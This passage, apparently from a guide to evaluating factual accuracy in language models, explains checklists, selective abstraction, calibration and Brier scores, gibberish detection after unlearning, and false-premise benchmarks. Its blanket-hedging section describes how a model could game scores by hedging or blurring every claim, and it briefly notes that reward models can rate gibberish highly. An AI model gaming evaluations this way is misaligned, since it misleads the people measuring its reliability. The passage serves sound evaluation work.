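That will often be impractical, because good rubrics take a lot of work. For GAMUT, Gemini researched each question on the web and drafted a rubric, then revised it by rechecking the sources and searching again. Human annotators corrected the result, and then the model and the annotators revised it once more. Meta's general pool of annotators could not improve on the model's drafts, so a small in-house team did the work after a quiz, practice examples and two training sessions. The process produced checklists for 1,813 fixed questions. A new question needs a new rubric, so the method is better suited to a benchmark that many people will reuse than to a one-off essay.

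Essays that can take many good forms are even harder to score. GAMUT's flexible lists allow for different examples, but only if someone can list the acceptable ones in advance. That works for dishes that use an ingredient, but less well for an essay on whether Mary I was a successful ruler. One writer might defend her reform of the navy, and another might argue that her burning of Protestants outweighs everything else. Both essays could be excellent while sharing few facts. A rubric could require "at least two reasons", but the judge would then have to decide what counts as a good reason, which is the kind of open judgment that GAMUT's conversion rules are meant to avoid.

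Length causes a similar problem. A rubric with 15 checks is designed for full accounts, so a good three-sentence answer scores poorly even when the reader wanted only three sentences. An evaluator can handle this by stating the expected length in the prompt and cutting the rubric to match. For essays that argue a case, a checklist can still cover the facts any competent answer would need, but a person has to judge the argument.

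## Scoring hedged and less specific statements

Claim checkers and checklists work best when a model either states a fact outright or leaves it out, but models often do something in between. A model that isn't sure which day the pilot Amelia Earhart was born might answer "probably in July 1897" or "in the late 1890s". It might also leave the date out of a biography without comment. She was born on July 24, 1897, so none of these responses is false, but none gives the full date.

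Three-way grading has no obvious category for hedged or less specific statements. A judge could mark "in the late 1890s" correct because it is true, incorrect because it doesn't match the reference answer, or abstained because the model didn't give a specific date. The table shows the score under each rule at L = 1.

| Response to "When was Amelia Earhart born?" | Any true answer is correct | Only the full date is correct | An incomplete answer is an abstention |
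|---|---|---|---|
| "July 24, 1897" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Probably in July 1897" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "In the late 1890s" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first rule would also give full credit to "in the nineteenth century". The second rule encourages the model to make up a day, as plain accuracy does. Under the third, "in the late 1890s" scores no higher than "I don't know", although it gives the reader much more information. In a biography, the missing date isn't scored unless a checklist includes it.

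"Probably in July 1897" is less specific than a full date because it omits the day, and it is hedged because of the word "probably". A less specific statement is still true or false, so an evaluator can check it as usual but also needs to measure the lost detail. A hedge is harder to check because one claim isn't enough to judge whether "probably" was the right word. The evaluator has to measure how often claims with the same hedge are true across many examples.

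### Answers at several levels of detail

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) deals with lost detail in short answers. According to Goren and colleagues, the paper starts from the observation that many factual questions have correct answers at several levels of detail, while standard tests accept only one. Yona and colleagues found that models tend to answer too specifically. They proposed sampling several answers to a question and merging them into one general enough to fit them all. For example, if five samples gave five different days in July 1897, the merged answer could be "July 1897".

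They also measure how informative an answer is, but only relative to other versions of the same answer. An evaluator can use this to rank "1897" above "the 1890s", but not to decide whether a biography loses more from a vague birth date or a vague birthplace.

### Selective abstraction

Goren and colleagues extend the idea to long texts with selective abstraction, a method that replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones for which the model's confidence is higher.

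1. The model writes a response.
2. The same model splits the response into claims.
3. It reads the full list of claims and states its confidence in each one.
4. For every claim below a chosen confidence threshold t, it writes a series of vaguer versions, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in each version.
5. The software keeps the most specific version with a confidence above t. If no version qualifies, it drops the claim.
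6. The model rewrites the selected claims as a connected text.

Suppose a model is 55% confident that Earhart was born on July 24, 1897, 90% confident that she was born in 1897 and 98% confident that she was born in the 1890s. The text keeps the full date at a threshold of 50%, but gives only the year at 85% and only the decade at 95%.

Goren and colleagues evaluate the result with two measures. *Risk* is the share of the text's claims that lack supporting evidence, or 1 minus precision. They used the Wikipedia-searching agent described earlier to check the claims. *Coverage* is the share of the original text's information that the new text keeps.

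They measure a claim's information by how far it narrows down what it could be describing. Let N be the number of things of the same type as the claim's subject, such as people, and n the number that fit the description. Then

I = 1 − log(n)/log(N)

A claim that fits everyone has an information value of 0, and one that fits a single person has a value of 1. The counts of matching people come from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, which listed 12,352,844 people at the time of the query. Of these, 20,313 were born in London, so "born in London" has a value of about 0.39. "Born in England" fits 135,340 people and has a value of about 0.28.

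The next table applies the formula to Earhart's date of birth. The total number of people is real, but the other counts are made up.

| Version | People who fit | Information | Coverage compared with the full date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born on July 24, 1897 | 140 | 0.70 | 100% |
| Born in 1897 | 50,000 | 0.34 | 48% |
| Born in the 1890s | 500,000 | 0.20 | 28% |

The logarithm keeps the values of less specific statements from falling close to zero. For example, "Born in 1897" fits more than 350 times as many people as a full birth date, but it keeps almost half of the information.

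### Turning lost detail into a score

Goren and colleagues report risk and coverage separately. An evaluator who needs one number can extend the penalty formula by scoring a true answer at its coverage, an abstention at 0 and a false answer at −L. This extension doesn't come from their paper. The confidence levels above give the following expected scores.

| Answer | Chance of being true | Credit if true | Score at L = 0 | At L = 1 | At L = 3 |
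|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "July 24, 1897" | 55% | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| "1897" | 90% | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| "The 1890s" | 98% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best answer becomes vaguer as the penalty rises, but "I don't know" is never the best choice at these penalties because the decade is a safe fallback. The formula t = L/(1 + L) no longer gives the right threshold for the full date, because it applies only when the alternative scores 0. At L = 1 the formula gives 50%, but giving only the year has an expected score of 0.34, so the full date is the better answer only if the model is more than 67% sure of it.

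To use this rule on a short test, an evaluator needs a list of acceptable answers at each level of specificity and the credit for each level. Dates and places have natural levels, but for a question such as why a treaty failed, someone would have to invent them.

### How well selective abstraction works

Goren and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.2, two open models from OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b) and two open Qwen3 models. The models wrote biographies of 183 people from the FActScore study and answered 76 LongFact prompts, spread evenly over its topics.

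Each threshold gives one pair of values for risk and coverage, and raising the threshold step by step traces a curve. A smaller area under this curve means fewer unsupported claims for the same amount of retained detail. The main comparison is with claim removal, which deletes every claim below the threshold instead of making it vaguer. The table gives the areas multiplied by 100, for removal and then for selective abstraction.

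| Model | Biographies | Reduction | LongFact | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.64 → 7.49 | 35.61% | 13.99 → 12.50 | 10.65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.43 → 44.56 | 26.26% | 36.42 → 28.99 | 20.40% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.96 → 59.03 | 16.81% | 32.38 → 27.86 | 13.95% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 46.99 → 40.31 | 14.22% | 15.79 → 14.02 | 11.25% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.90 → 41.09 | 10.47% | 30.27 → 27.26 | 9.93% |

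The paper's largest reduction, 35.61%, is GPT-5.2's result on biographies. The average reduction is 20.68% on biographies and 13.24% on LongFact. Because GPT-5.2 started from a small area, its reduction was about 4 points, compared with about 16 for gpt-oss-120b. Still, making doubtful claims vaguer beat deleting them in all ten comparisons, which is good evidence that deletion loses correct information that a vaguer claim would keep.

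The closest competing method asks the model to revise each doubtful claim freely, without first writing a series of vaguer versions. On average, selective abstraction reduced the area by a further 7% on biographies and 8% on LongFact, but gpt-oss-120b did very slightly worse with it on biographies. The simpler method may therefore provide most of the benefit.

The other five methods each produce a single result instead of a curve, so Goren and colleagues compared risk at the same coverage:

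- The model revises its whole response once.
- The model revises its whole response several times.
- A prompt tells the model to match its level of detail to its uncertainty as it writes.
- The model writes five responses and merges them, as Yona and colleagues proposed for short answers.
- The model checks its own draft with a procedure called Chain-of-Verification.

On average, the risk was about 4 to 26 percentage points higher with these methods. The only exception for an individual model was gpt-oss-20b on LongFact, where the risk was about 2 points lower when the whole response was revised once.

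A biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b shows both the benefits and the limits.

| Threshold | Risk | Coverage | Date of birth given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 100% | August 4, 1899 |
| 75% | 38.2% | 68.2% | The 1890s |
| 98% | 16.7% | 17.9% | The 1890s |

Cukor was born on July 7, 1899, so the vaguer version replaced a false claim with a true one. But the biography at the 75% threshold still dated his death to August 11, 1993, ten years too late, because the model had high confidence in that date. The biography at 98% ended with the claim that at the end of his life "Cukor was an older adult".

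Editing claims separately can also distort their combined meaning. In an answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, Qwen3-30B Thinking first wrote that the campaign had raised $115 million in eight weeks and another $2.8 million during the 2010s. At a threshold of 90%, only the $2.8 million figure remained, and a reader would take it for the total.

Even so, human and model judges generally preferred the edited responses to the originals, though the strength of the preference depended on which model wrote the responses. A developer can also choose an acceptable error rate and use the method to set the threshold. For each claim in a set of practice responses, the software finds the lowest threshold at which the selected version is correct, then uses these values to pick one threshold for new responses. In repeated trials, the error rate was close to the target, with some variation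 between runs.

### What coverage leaves out

A text can have high coverage without keeping much true information, because the formula counts as much information in a false date as in a true one. Deleting an invented detail therefore lowers coverage just as deleting a fact does. The formula also doesn't account for importance. A claim that fits only one person has the maximum value of 1, whether it describes her greatest achievement or her house number.

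Coverage also depends on the model's first draft. A model that starts with two cautious sentences and keeps both has 100% coverage, while one that starts with forty claims and makes half of them vaguer has less, even if its final text is far more informative. Coverage is therefore a good way to compare editing methods on the same draft, but to compare different models, an evaluator needs a fixed list of facts, like the checklists in the previous section.

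The counts are rough, too. Wikidata mostly lists people with some public record, and the formula treats everyone on the list as equally likely to be the subject. Goren and colleagues compared the formula's values with web research and human judgments and found enough agreement for their experiments, but they don't recommend it as a general definition. Summaries and medical or legal texts would need their own measures.

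### Asking for a level of accuracy

A user could ask for a certain level of accuracy from the start instead of editing a finished text. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, to write biographies in which the share of correct facts is at least what the user requests. They took the model's own biographies and removed the facts it was least confident in until the rest met the target. They then trained the model on 3,302 of these edited examples. Unlike selective abstraction, this procedure deletes facts rather than making them vaguer.

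The table shows how many of the biographies of 183 new people met each target.

| Method | At least 80% correct | At least 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Request in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Request in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

The request alone didn't help this model. Training helped, but at the 80% target the gain over no request was about five biographies. Oddly, the last row shows that users who wanted 90% would have done better to ask for 100%, because 23.6% of the biographies written for that request were entirely correct and so also met the 90% target.

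The wording of the prompt may explain some of the failures. It requested information the model was, say, 80% confident in, but a biography passed if at least 80% of its facts were correct. If a model followed the prompt exactly and wrote 20 independent facts in each biography, each 80% likely to be true, only about 63% of its biographies would pass.

Gong and colleagues also report that the trained model gives more information at the same accuracy. But they define informativeness in two ways, first as the number of supported facts relative to the text's length and later as the total number of facts, "whether correct or not". Under the second definition, an invented fact makes a biography more informative. The adherence figures don't have this problem, though they cover only one small model and one kind of text.

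### Scoring expressed confidence

A hedge such as "probably" keeps the claim and indicates how far to trust it. In *Reducing Conversational Agents' Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022) call a chatbot linguistically calibrated if the doubt or confidence in its wording matches how likely it is to be right. They found that the chatbots of the time were poorly calibrated in this sense.

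A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on. Applying this to prose requires a probability for each hedging phrase, and people disagree about whether "probably" means 60% or 90%. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated predictions about related questions. This avoids assigning a fixed probability to each hedge, but the evaluator needs readers, or a model that stands in for them, and a set of questions for each text.

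With a number for each claim, an evaluator can use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If q is the stated probability and o is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the score for that claim is

(q − o)²

A lower score is better. Suppose a model writes that Earhart was "probably" born in July 1897 and "may have been" born in Kansas City. The evaluator treats "probably" as 80% and "may have been" as 40%. The first claim is true, but the second is false because she was born in Atchison, Kansas.

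| How the model states the claims | Born in July 1897 (true) | Born in Kansas City (false) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hedges above | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Both as certain | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both as 50% likely | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The hedged version does best because the doubt is greater where the model is wrong. A model also can't improve its expected score by misstating its confidence. If a claim's real chance of being true is p, the expected score is

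p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when q equals p. The first term doesn't depend on q and is close to zero for claims that are almost certainly true or false. Padding a text with obvious truths therefore improves its average Brier score, just as it improves precision.

### Why calibration error does not measure hallucination

Some benchmarks publish a calibration error, which is the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, reports one alongside accuracy. According to Kalai and colleagues, most models had calibration errors above 70% and all had accuracy below 30%. These figures probably date from their June 2025 review of leaderboards. The exam's creators describe calibration error as a loose indicator of hallucination.

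Kalai and colleagues disagree and give two counterexamples, both models that always state 0% confidence. The first is always wrong, so it has no calibration error, although every answer is false. The second is always right, so it has a calibration error of 100%, although it never hallucinates. The table adds two less extreme models, and its last column shows that the Brier score also fails on the two counterexamples.

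| Model | Wrong answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, always states 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Always right, always states 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Right 30% of the time, always states 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Right 30% of the time, accurately states 90% on a quarter of its answers and 10% on the rest | 70% | 0% | 0.09 |

Kalai and colleagues argue that it may often be better to withhold an answer than to give it with a stated confidence of 0%, particularly when users ignore warnings about low confidence. They are replying to the possible objection that a false answer marked this way misleads nobody and so barely counts as a hallucination. Withholding seems right for a chatbot, where people may copy the answer and leave out the warning, but the warning may be enough for an expert who wants candidate answers to check.

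The last two rows are more useful in practice. Both models give the same share of wrong answers and are perfectly calibrated, but only the last one helps a user decide which answers to trust. The Brier score reflects this difference, while calibration error does not. Neither metric shows that 70% of the answers are wrong, so an evaluator should always publish the error rate too.

One remedy in training is to combine accuracy and confidence in a single reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) gives a model a point for a correct answer and subtracts its Brier score. A model that is always wrong at 0% confidence then earns 0, whereas the Brier score alone would rate it perfect. A model that honestly states its chance p of being right earns p² on average, so it gains by being right more often as well as by being honest.

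### Blanket hedging

When hedges or vague statements affect a score, a model might put "possibly" in front of every claim or replace every date with a century. The measures differ in how much this can raise its score.

| Measure | "Possibly" in front of every claim | Every claim made vaguer |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way grading | Depends on the judge's rule for hedges | Depends on the judge's rule for incomplete answers |
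| Precision | No change if the checker ignores the hedge, close to 100% if it checks whether the claim is *possible* | Rises |
| F1@K | Changes with precision | Rises, because a vague claim counts as much as a precise one |
| Checklist with partial credit | Depends on the judge's rule for hedges | Usually falls, because a vague claim earns only part of the credit |
| Risk and coverage | Risk changes as precision does, and the information formula has no rule for hedges | Both fall |
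| Calibration error | Can fall to 0 if the hedge matches the model's average accuracy | Improves only if the stated confidence matches accuracy better |
| Brier score | Can improve, but less than with well-placed hedges | Usually improves if the model is surer of the vague claims and says so |

If "possibly" stands for 50%, a claim hedged with it gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether it is true or false. Stating every claim as certain gives an average score equal to the share of false claims. Lower scores are better, so hedging every claim improves the score of any model that is wrong more than 25% of the time. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, it worsens the score from 0.05 to 0.25.

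A sensible way to score hedged text is to record the claim and the hedge separately. If a response says someone "may have been born in Kansas City", the evaluator checks "born in Kansas City" as if the model had stated it outright, records "may have been" as a numerical confidence level, and publishes the number assigned to each hedging phrase. A general warning at the end of a response, such as "some details may be inaccurate", shouldn't change the confidence recorded for any particular claim, because it doesn't identify which claims are doubtful.

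The evaluator can then detect blanket hedging by comparing the error rates of hedged and plain claims. If 40% of a model's hedged claims are false but only 5% of its plain ones are, readers can use the hedges to decide which claims to check. If both rates are 20%, the hedges don't help with that. A model that hedges every claim leaves no plain ones to compare, so the evaluator should also report the share of claims that are hedged.

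## Scoring output that makes no sense

Every scoring method so far assumes that a response means something. Occasionally a language model produces text that doesn't, such as random characters, one word over and over, or word salad (real words that form no meaningful sentence). In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) retrained a small model to forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster. They then asked it which British ship gave its name to Challenger Deep, the deepest point in the ocean. The output was a jumble that included the word "go" more than ten times in a row.

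Unintelligible output isn't a hallucination, because it isn't plausible and contains no statement that could be false. It is also less dangerous, since a reader can see at once that something has gone wrong but can easily miss a false date of birth.

### How the theory includes nonsense

The main theorem of Kalai and colleagues links generating text to the simpler task of telling valid texts from errors. Take all plausible texts and divide them into a valid set V and an error set E. Build a test in which half the texts are valid ones from the training data and half are random errors. Then use the language model as a classifier that accepts a text if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If this classifier gets a share m of the test wrong, the model's rate of generating errors is at least

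2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and the total the training data gives them. It is usually small after the first stage of training. If the classifier gets 10% of the test wrong and the other two terms are negligible, at least 20% of the model's output will be errors.

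Kalai and colleagues divide texts into nonsense, errors and valid texts, and redefine the error rate as the probability of generating nonsense or an error. They assume that neither the training data nor the classification test contains nonsense. The same bound then applies to the combined rate.

The bound therefore can't show which kind of failure a model produces. A model with a 20% error rate satisfies a bound of 20% whether its errors are all false birthdays or all gibberish. Counting nonsense as an error also weakens what the theorem implies about hallucination, because the 20% is no longer a minimum for plausible errors alone.

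Researchers grouped the two failures together years before ChatGPT. *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kalai, Kamath et al., 2018) starts by observing that a model can generate nonsense even when its training made real text as probable as possible. Its example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the model produced a sentence that begins "They also point to ninety nine point six billion dollars" and goes on to mention interest rates, stores and Mexico. Most short runs of words in it look like newspaper text, but the sentence as a whole means nothing.

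Hanneke and colleagues' remedy is to let the model consult an oracle, a person or program that marks clearly invalid examples. For mathematical formulas, the oracle could be the typesetting software, which rejects a formula with mismatched brackets. They also discuss generated articles that look like published mathematics but contain no valid proof. Those errors are plausible, yet they get the same "invalid" label as mismatched brackets. One label is enough to train a model to avoid both, but an evaluator measuring the hallucination rate has to separate them.

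### Wrong or abstained?

A grader that can only label answers correct, wrong or abstained has to mark gibberish as wrong or abstained. If a model answers 100 questions with 40 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 30 pieces of gibberish, its wrong answers total 60 if gibberish is marked wrong and 30 if it is marked abstained.

| Label for gibberish | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Reward form at t = 0.5 |
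|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −20 | −140 | 40 |
| Abstained | 10 | −50 | 55 |

Marking gibberish as wrong raises the apparent hallucination rate from 30% to 60%, but marking it as an abstention gives the model the same credit as an honest "I don't know".

SimpleQA's grading suggests the second label, abstention. On the question about the 2010 Frank Rosenblatt Award, a response that names no one is an abstention, so "go go go" would count as one. A judge might still mark it incorrect, so the score can depend on the judge. If the judge followed the rule literally, a model that produced only gibberish would score 0 at L = 1, higher than both GPT-5-mini and o4-mini.

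Something similar happens in unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest, for example to protect someone's privacy. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as forgotten if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any version of the question, so gibberish counts as forgetting. The table shows their results for Ministral 3B, a small open model, after it unlearned four topics with each of five methods.

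| Unlearning method | Facts still revealed | Gibberish responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.2% |
| NPO | 36% | 12.8% |
| PDU | 15% | 58.0% |
| GradDiff | 6% | 94.1% |
| JensUn | 4% | 73.2% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 0.0% |

JensUn left the model producing gibberish almost three-quarters of the time, while JensUn++, the researchers' new method, taught it to decline politely. JensUn trained the model to say "No idea", but it often produced "NoNoNo..." instead. The first column doesn't show this difference, and the two methods look almost equally good there.

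The judge is instructed to count gibberish as a failure on questions about things the model should still know. Gibberish can therefore raise one score and lower another, and only a separate gibberish rate shows what happened.

### Precision with no claims

A claim extractor may find nothing to extract from gibberish. Precision is then 0/0, which is undefined, so the evaluator has to choose a convention. Suppose a model writes ten biographies, eight with a precision of 80% and two that are gibberish.

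| Convention for a text with no claims | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 80% |
| Count it as 0% | 64% |
| Count it as 100% | 84% |

Excluding gibberish from the average favours models that break down on difficult subjects, because their worst responses aren't counted. Scoring it 0%, as VeriScore in effect does, gives it the same score as a biography in which every claim is false. Scoring it 100% looks absurd, but a rule that only penalises false claims does the same, because gibberish contains none.

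The extractor may also find claims where there are none. It might turn the trigram model's sentence into a claim about interest rates in Mexico, which the judge would mark as unsupported, so the gibberish would count as a hallucination. But output that repeats one true sentence can get a perfect score, as in the Biden example.

Checklists avoid the division by zero, but GAMUT's formula gives both gibberish and refusals a score of 0 because they miss every check. Whichever method they use, evaluators need to separate responses without claims into abstentions, texts with nothing to check and gibberish, and count each group.

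### Checking intelligibility first

The better approach is to check whether a response is intelligible before scoring its facts.

1. A judge reads the question and the response and decides only whether the response makes sense.
2. The evaluator records unintelligible responses in a category of their own.
3. The intelligible responses go on to three-way grading, claim checking or a checklist.
4. The evaluator publishes the gibberish rate beside the factual score.

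Gibberish should stay in the denominator. In the 100-question example, dropping the 30 unintelligible responses would raise accuracy from 40% to 57% without any more correct answers. If the evaluator needs a single score, gibberish should score no higher than an abstention. Scoring it at 0 in the penalty form is lenient, since "I don't know" at least tells the user that the model has no answer. But a full error penalty treats gibberish as if it could mislead someone.

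Peleg and colleagues published the instructions for their gibberish judge, and other evaluators could adapt them. The judge answers yes or no according to these rules.

| Gibberish | Not gibberish |
|---|---|
| Random or garbled characters | A refusal, even an unhelpful one |
| Loops such as "the the the the" | A wrong answer in clear language |
| Word salad, such as "Purple Monday calculates the refusal of seventeen" | A confident false statement |
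| A correct answer with incoherent fragments around it | A partial or vague answer that makes sense |
| A coherent start that trails off into nonsense | Technical terms, even when the model uses them wrongly |
| A mixture of languages that destroys the meaning | A deliberately multilingual response |

The right-hand column matters most because it keeps the check from becoming a second accuracy test. A hallucination passes the check and goes on to factual scoring.

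In a study with 14 participants, the judge and the human graders disagreed on only 4 of 278 responses. Most of the responses received three human verdicts, which were unanimous 95.9% of the time. When people instead chose the better of two answers, they were unanimous on only 54.1% of the corresponding questions, so intelligibility is much easier to judge than quality.

However, those responses were at most 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the rules don't transfer well to essays. A response counts as gibberish if any part of it is incoherent, so one garbled sentence would make an entire 1,500-word essay count as gibberish. For essays, it makes more sense to check each paragraph separately, score the ones that pass and report how much of the text failed.

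Coherent but irrelevant text also passes the check for gibberish. When Peleg and colleagues asked which launch pad Challenger used, one model began, "Space is not the only frontier where space and time are relative." The sentence is readable, so it isn't gibberish under these rules. It also names no launch pad, so a three-way grader could mark it as an abstention. An evaluator who sees many such responses needs a separate label for off-topic answers.

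### Repetition counts and perplexity

Running a judge on every response costs money, so an evaluator might prefer a simple statistic. One option is to measure repetition by counting pairs of neighbouring words and calculating their entropy,

H = −Σ f log₂ f

where f is each pair's share of all the pairs. Entropy is low when a few pairs make up most of the text. In "no no no no no no no", all six pairs are the same, so H is 0. In "Amelia Earhart was born in Atchison, Kansas", the six pairs are all different and H is log₂ 6, or about 2.58. But "Purple Monday calculates the refusal of seventeen" also has six different pairs and gets exactly the same score. Repetition measures catch loops and miss word salad. They can also flag a song with a refrain.

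Another option is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the words of a text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Ordinary prose whose words have a typical probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10. Word salad with a typical probability of 0.0001 has a perplexity of 10,000, so it stands out. A loop doesn't. Suppose the first "no" has a probability of 0.001 and each of the next 49 has a probability of 0.99. The perplexity is about 1.16, which makes the loop look far more natural than the prose. (These probabilities are invented.)

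A loop gets a high probability because a language model predicts each word from the words before it. The model learns from lists, tables and song lyrics that text that has just repeated will often repeat again. If the output is repeating "no", each extra "no" makes another more likely. If the software always picks the most probable next word, the model may never leave the loop.

| Output | Repetition measure | High-perplexity filter | Judge |
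|---|---|---|---|
| A long loop | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Word salad or random characters | Usually misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| A song with a refrain | May flag it wrongly | Passes it | Should pass it |
| A passage full of rare names | Passes it | May flag it wrongly | Should pass it |
| A fluent false statement | Passes it | Usually passes it | Passes it |

The two statistics together detect most kinds of gibberish, and the judge can then decide the flagged cases. An undamaged model should calculate the perplexity, because a damaged one may assign high probability to its own gibberish. Both statistics average over the whole text, so they can miss a long answer that turns into gibberish only in its last few lines.

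### Where gibberish still occurs

Unaltered models rarely produce gibberish. Peleg and colleagues' judge flagged 0.4% of responses from Llama 3.2 3B and 0.2% from Ministral 3B before the models underwent unlearning. The judge disagreed with people 1.4% of the time, which is more than either rate, so some or all of those flags could be mistakes. At a rate of 0.4%, scoring gibberish as "wrong" rather than "abstained" changes a score at L = 1 by only 0.4 points per hundred questions.

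After unlearning with the four older methods, the rates on questions about the forgotten topics ranged from 12.8% to 94.1% across the two models. The damage can also spread to harmless questions. After one method, RMU, the model produced gibberish for all ten test questions that used the word "Challenger" in another sense, including one about the Dodge car. When the word had a lower-case "c", the model gave readable answers, though many were wrong. A random sample of general questions could easily miss a fault like this.

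Standard benchmarks can also miss output that makes no sense. A multiple-choice test requires only a letter per question, so a model can pass it without being able to write a paragraph. In one setting that the researchers tried and rejected for Qwen3.5-9B, the model revealed none of the facts it was supposed to forget, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 79.8% to 78.8%. But its longer answers were so repetitive that their entropy measure fell by about two-thirds. When a judge compared its answers with the original model's, it earned only 4% of the available credit (50% would have meant equal quality).

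Heavy compression, which saves memory by storing a model's internal numbers less precisely, can also damage its writing, so an evaluator should check the compressed version rather than rely on results for the original. Reinforcement learning carries a risk too. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading reward models, which rate responses during training, can score gibberish above meaningful answers.

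## Scoring answers to nonsensical or false-premise questions

A good response to a nonsensical or false-premise question explains what is wrong with the question. For example, "What is the largest prime number?" has no answer because there is always a larger prime. "I don't know" is a poor response because it suggests that a largest prime exists and the model hasn't learned it.

Nonsensical and false-premise questions cannot be answered as posed, even with more information. Some ask for something impossible, use an invented term or have no meaning at all. Others have a false premise, an untrue assumption that rules out any direct answer. For example, "Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" wrongly assumes that relativity won him the prize, when the prize committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect.

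Three-way grading needs a reference answer, and these questions don't have one. A judge that looks for a number would probably grade responses to the prime question like this.

| Response | Likely label | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "There isn't one, because the primes never end." | Abstained | 0 |
| "There isn't one, because all primes are odd." | Abstained | 0 |
| "I don't know." | Abstained | 0 |
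| "It is 97." | Wrong | −1 |

The first response is the only good one, but it scores the same as the next two. An evaluator can fix this by writing a reference diagnosis for each question, such as "there are infinitely many primes". A response that gives the diagnosis earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a response that accepts the premise loses L points. The second response reaches the right verdict, but its reason is false because 2 is both prime and even, so it shouldn't get full credit.

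### Impossible tasks

*BSBench* (Erziev, 2025) contains 40 tasks that a model should be able to recognise as impossible with roughly high-school knowledge. Twenty-five are mathematical, such as drawing a triangle with sides of 1, 4 and 8, where the two shorter sides are too short to meet. Eight break a law of nature, such as naming an object that can travel from Earth to the Sun in 2 seconds, a trip that takes light more than 8 minutes. Five are logical puzzles, and two are beyond current technology.

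A judge reads each response and decides whether it "unambiguously" states that the request is impossible. The score is the share of tasks where the response doesn't say this, so lower is better. Erziev tested nine models, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and all failed a substantial share of the tasks. These models are now more than a year old. With only 40 tasks, the score of a model that fails half of them has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

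The instructions may have caused some of the failures. They required the model to solve the task in one go, without asking for clarification, and to finish with a line beginning "Final answer". A model could still write "Final answer: impossible", but the wording pushes it towards offering a solution.

The judge also gets no reference diagnosis, so it could pass a response with a false explanation. One of the tasks is debatable. It asks for a way to travel from Mongolia to Kazakhstan without crossing more than one border. This is impossible by land because the countries don't touch, but "Take a direct flight" is a reasonable reply that the judge would have to fail. Erziev had already rewritten several tasks that turned out to be possible. Before using such a set, an evaluator should ask someone who didn't write it to try to solve every task.

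Erziev also replaced the correct option in each question of GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. When the replacement was "There is no correct answer", models chose it much less often than they had chosen the original answer, and scores fell by around 50% on average. When it was a meaningless phrase, models nearly always picked one of the listed options anyway. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it suspected an error in the question, then answered "B". The scoring software reads only the letter, so it counted this as a failure, although a person would have seen the warning.

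### Invented terms and real ones that look invented

A model can't prove that a term doesn't exist the way it can prove that a triangle is impossible. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a test from 62,411 invented terms and names. They made technical terms by recombining parts of real ones, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". They made names by joining a common phrase to a distinctive word, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then searched for each term and name in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books and academic papers, and discarded any that appeared there.

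Some prompts ask directly whether the term exists. Others assume it exists and ask what it means, when it originated or where it was discovered. A judge decides whether each response abstains, and the hallucination rate is the share of responses that don't. In a check on 120 responses, the judge agreed with four human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

The table shows hallucination rates for about 1,000 of the invented technical terms.

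| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.7% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% |

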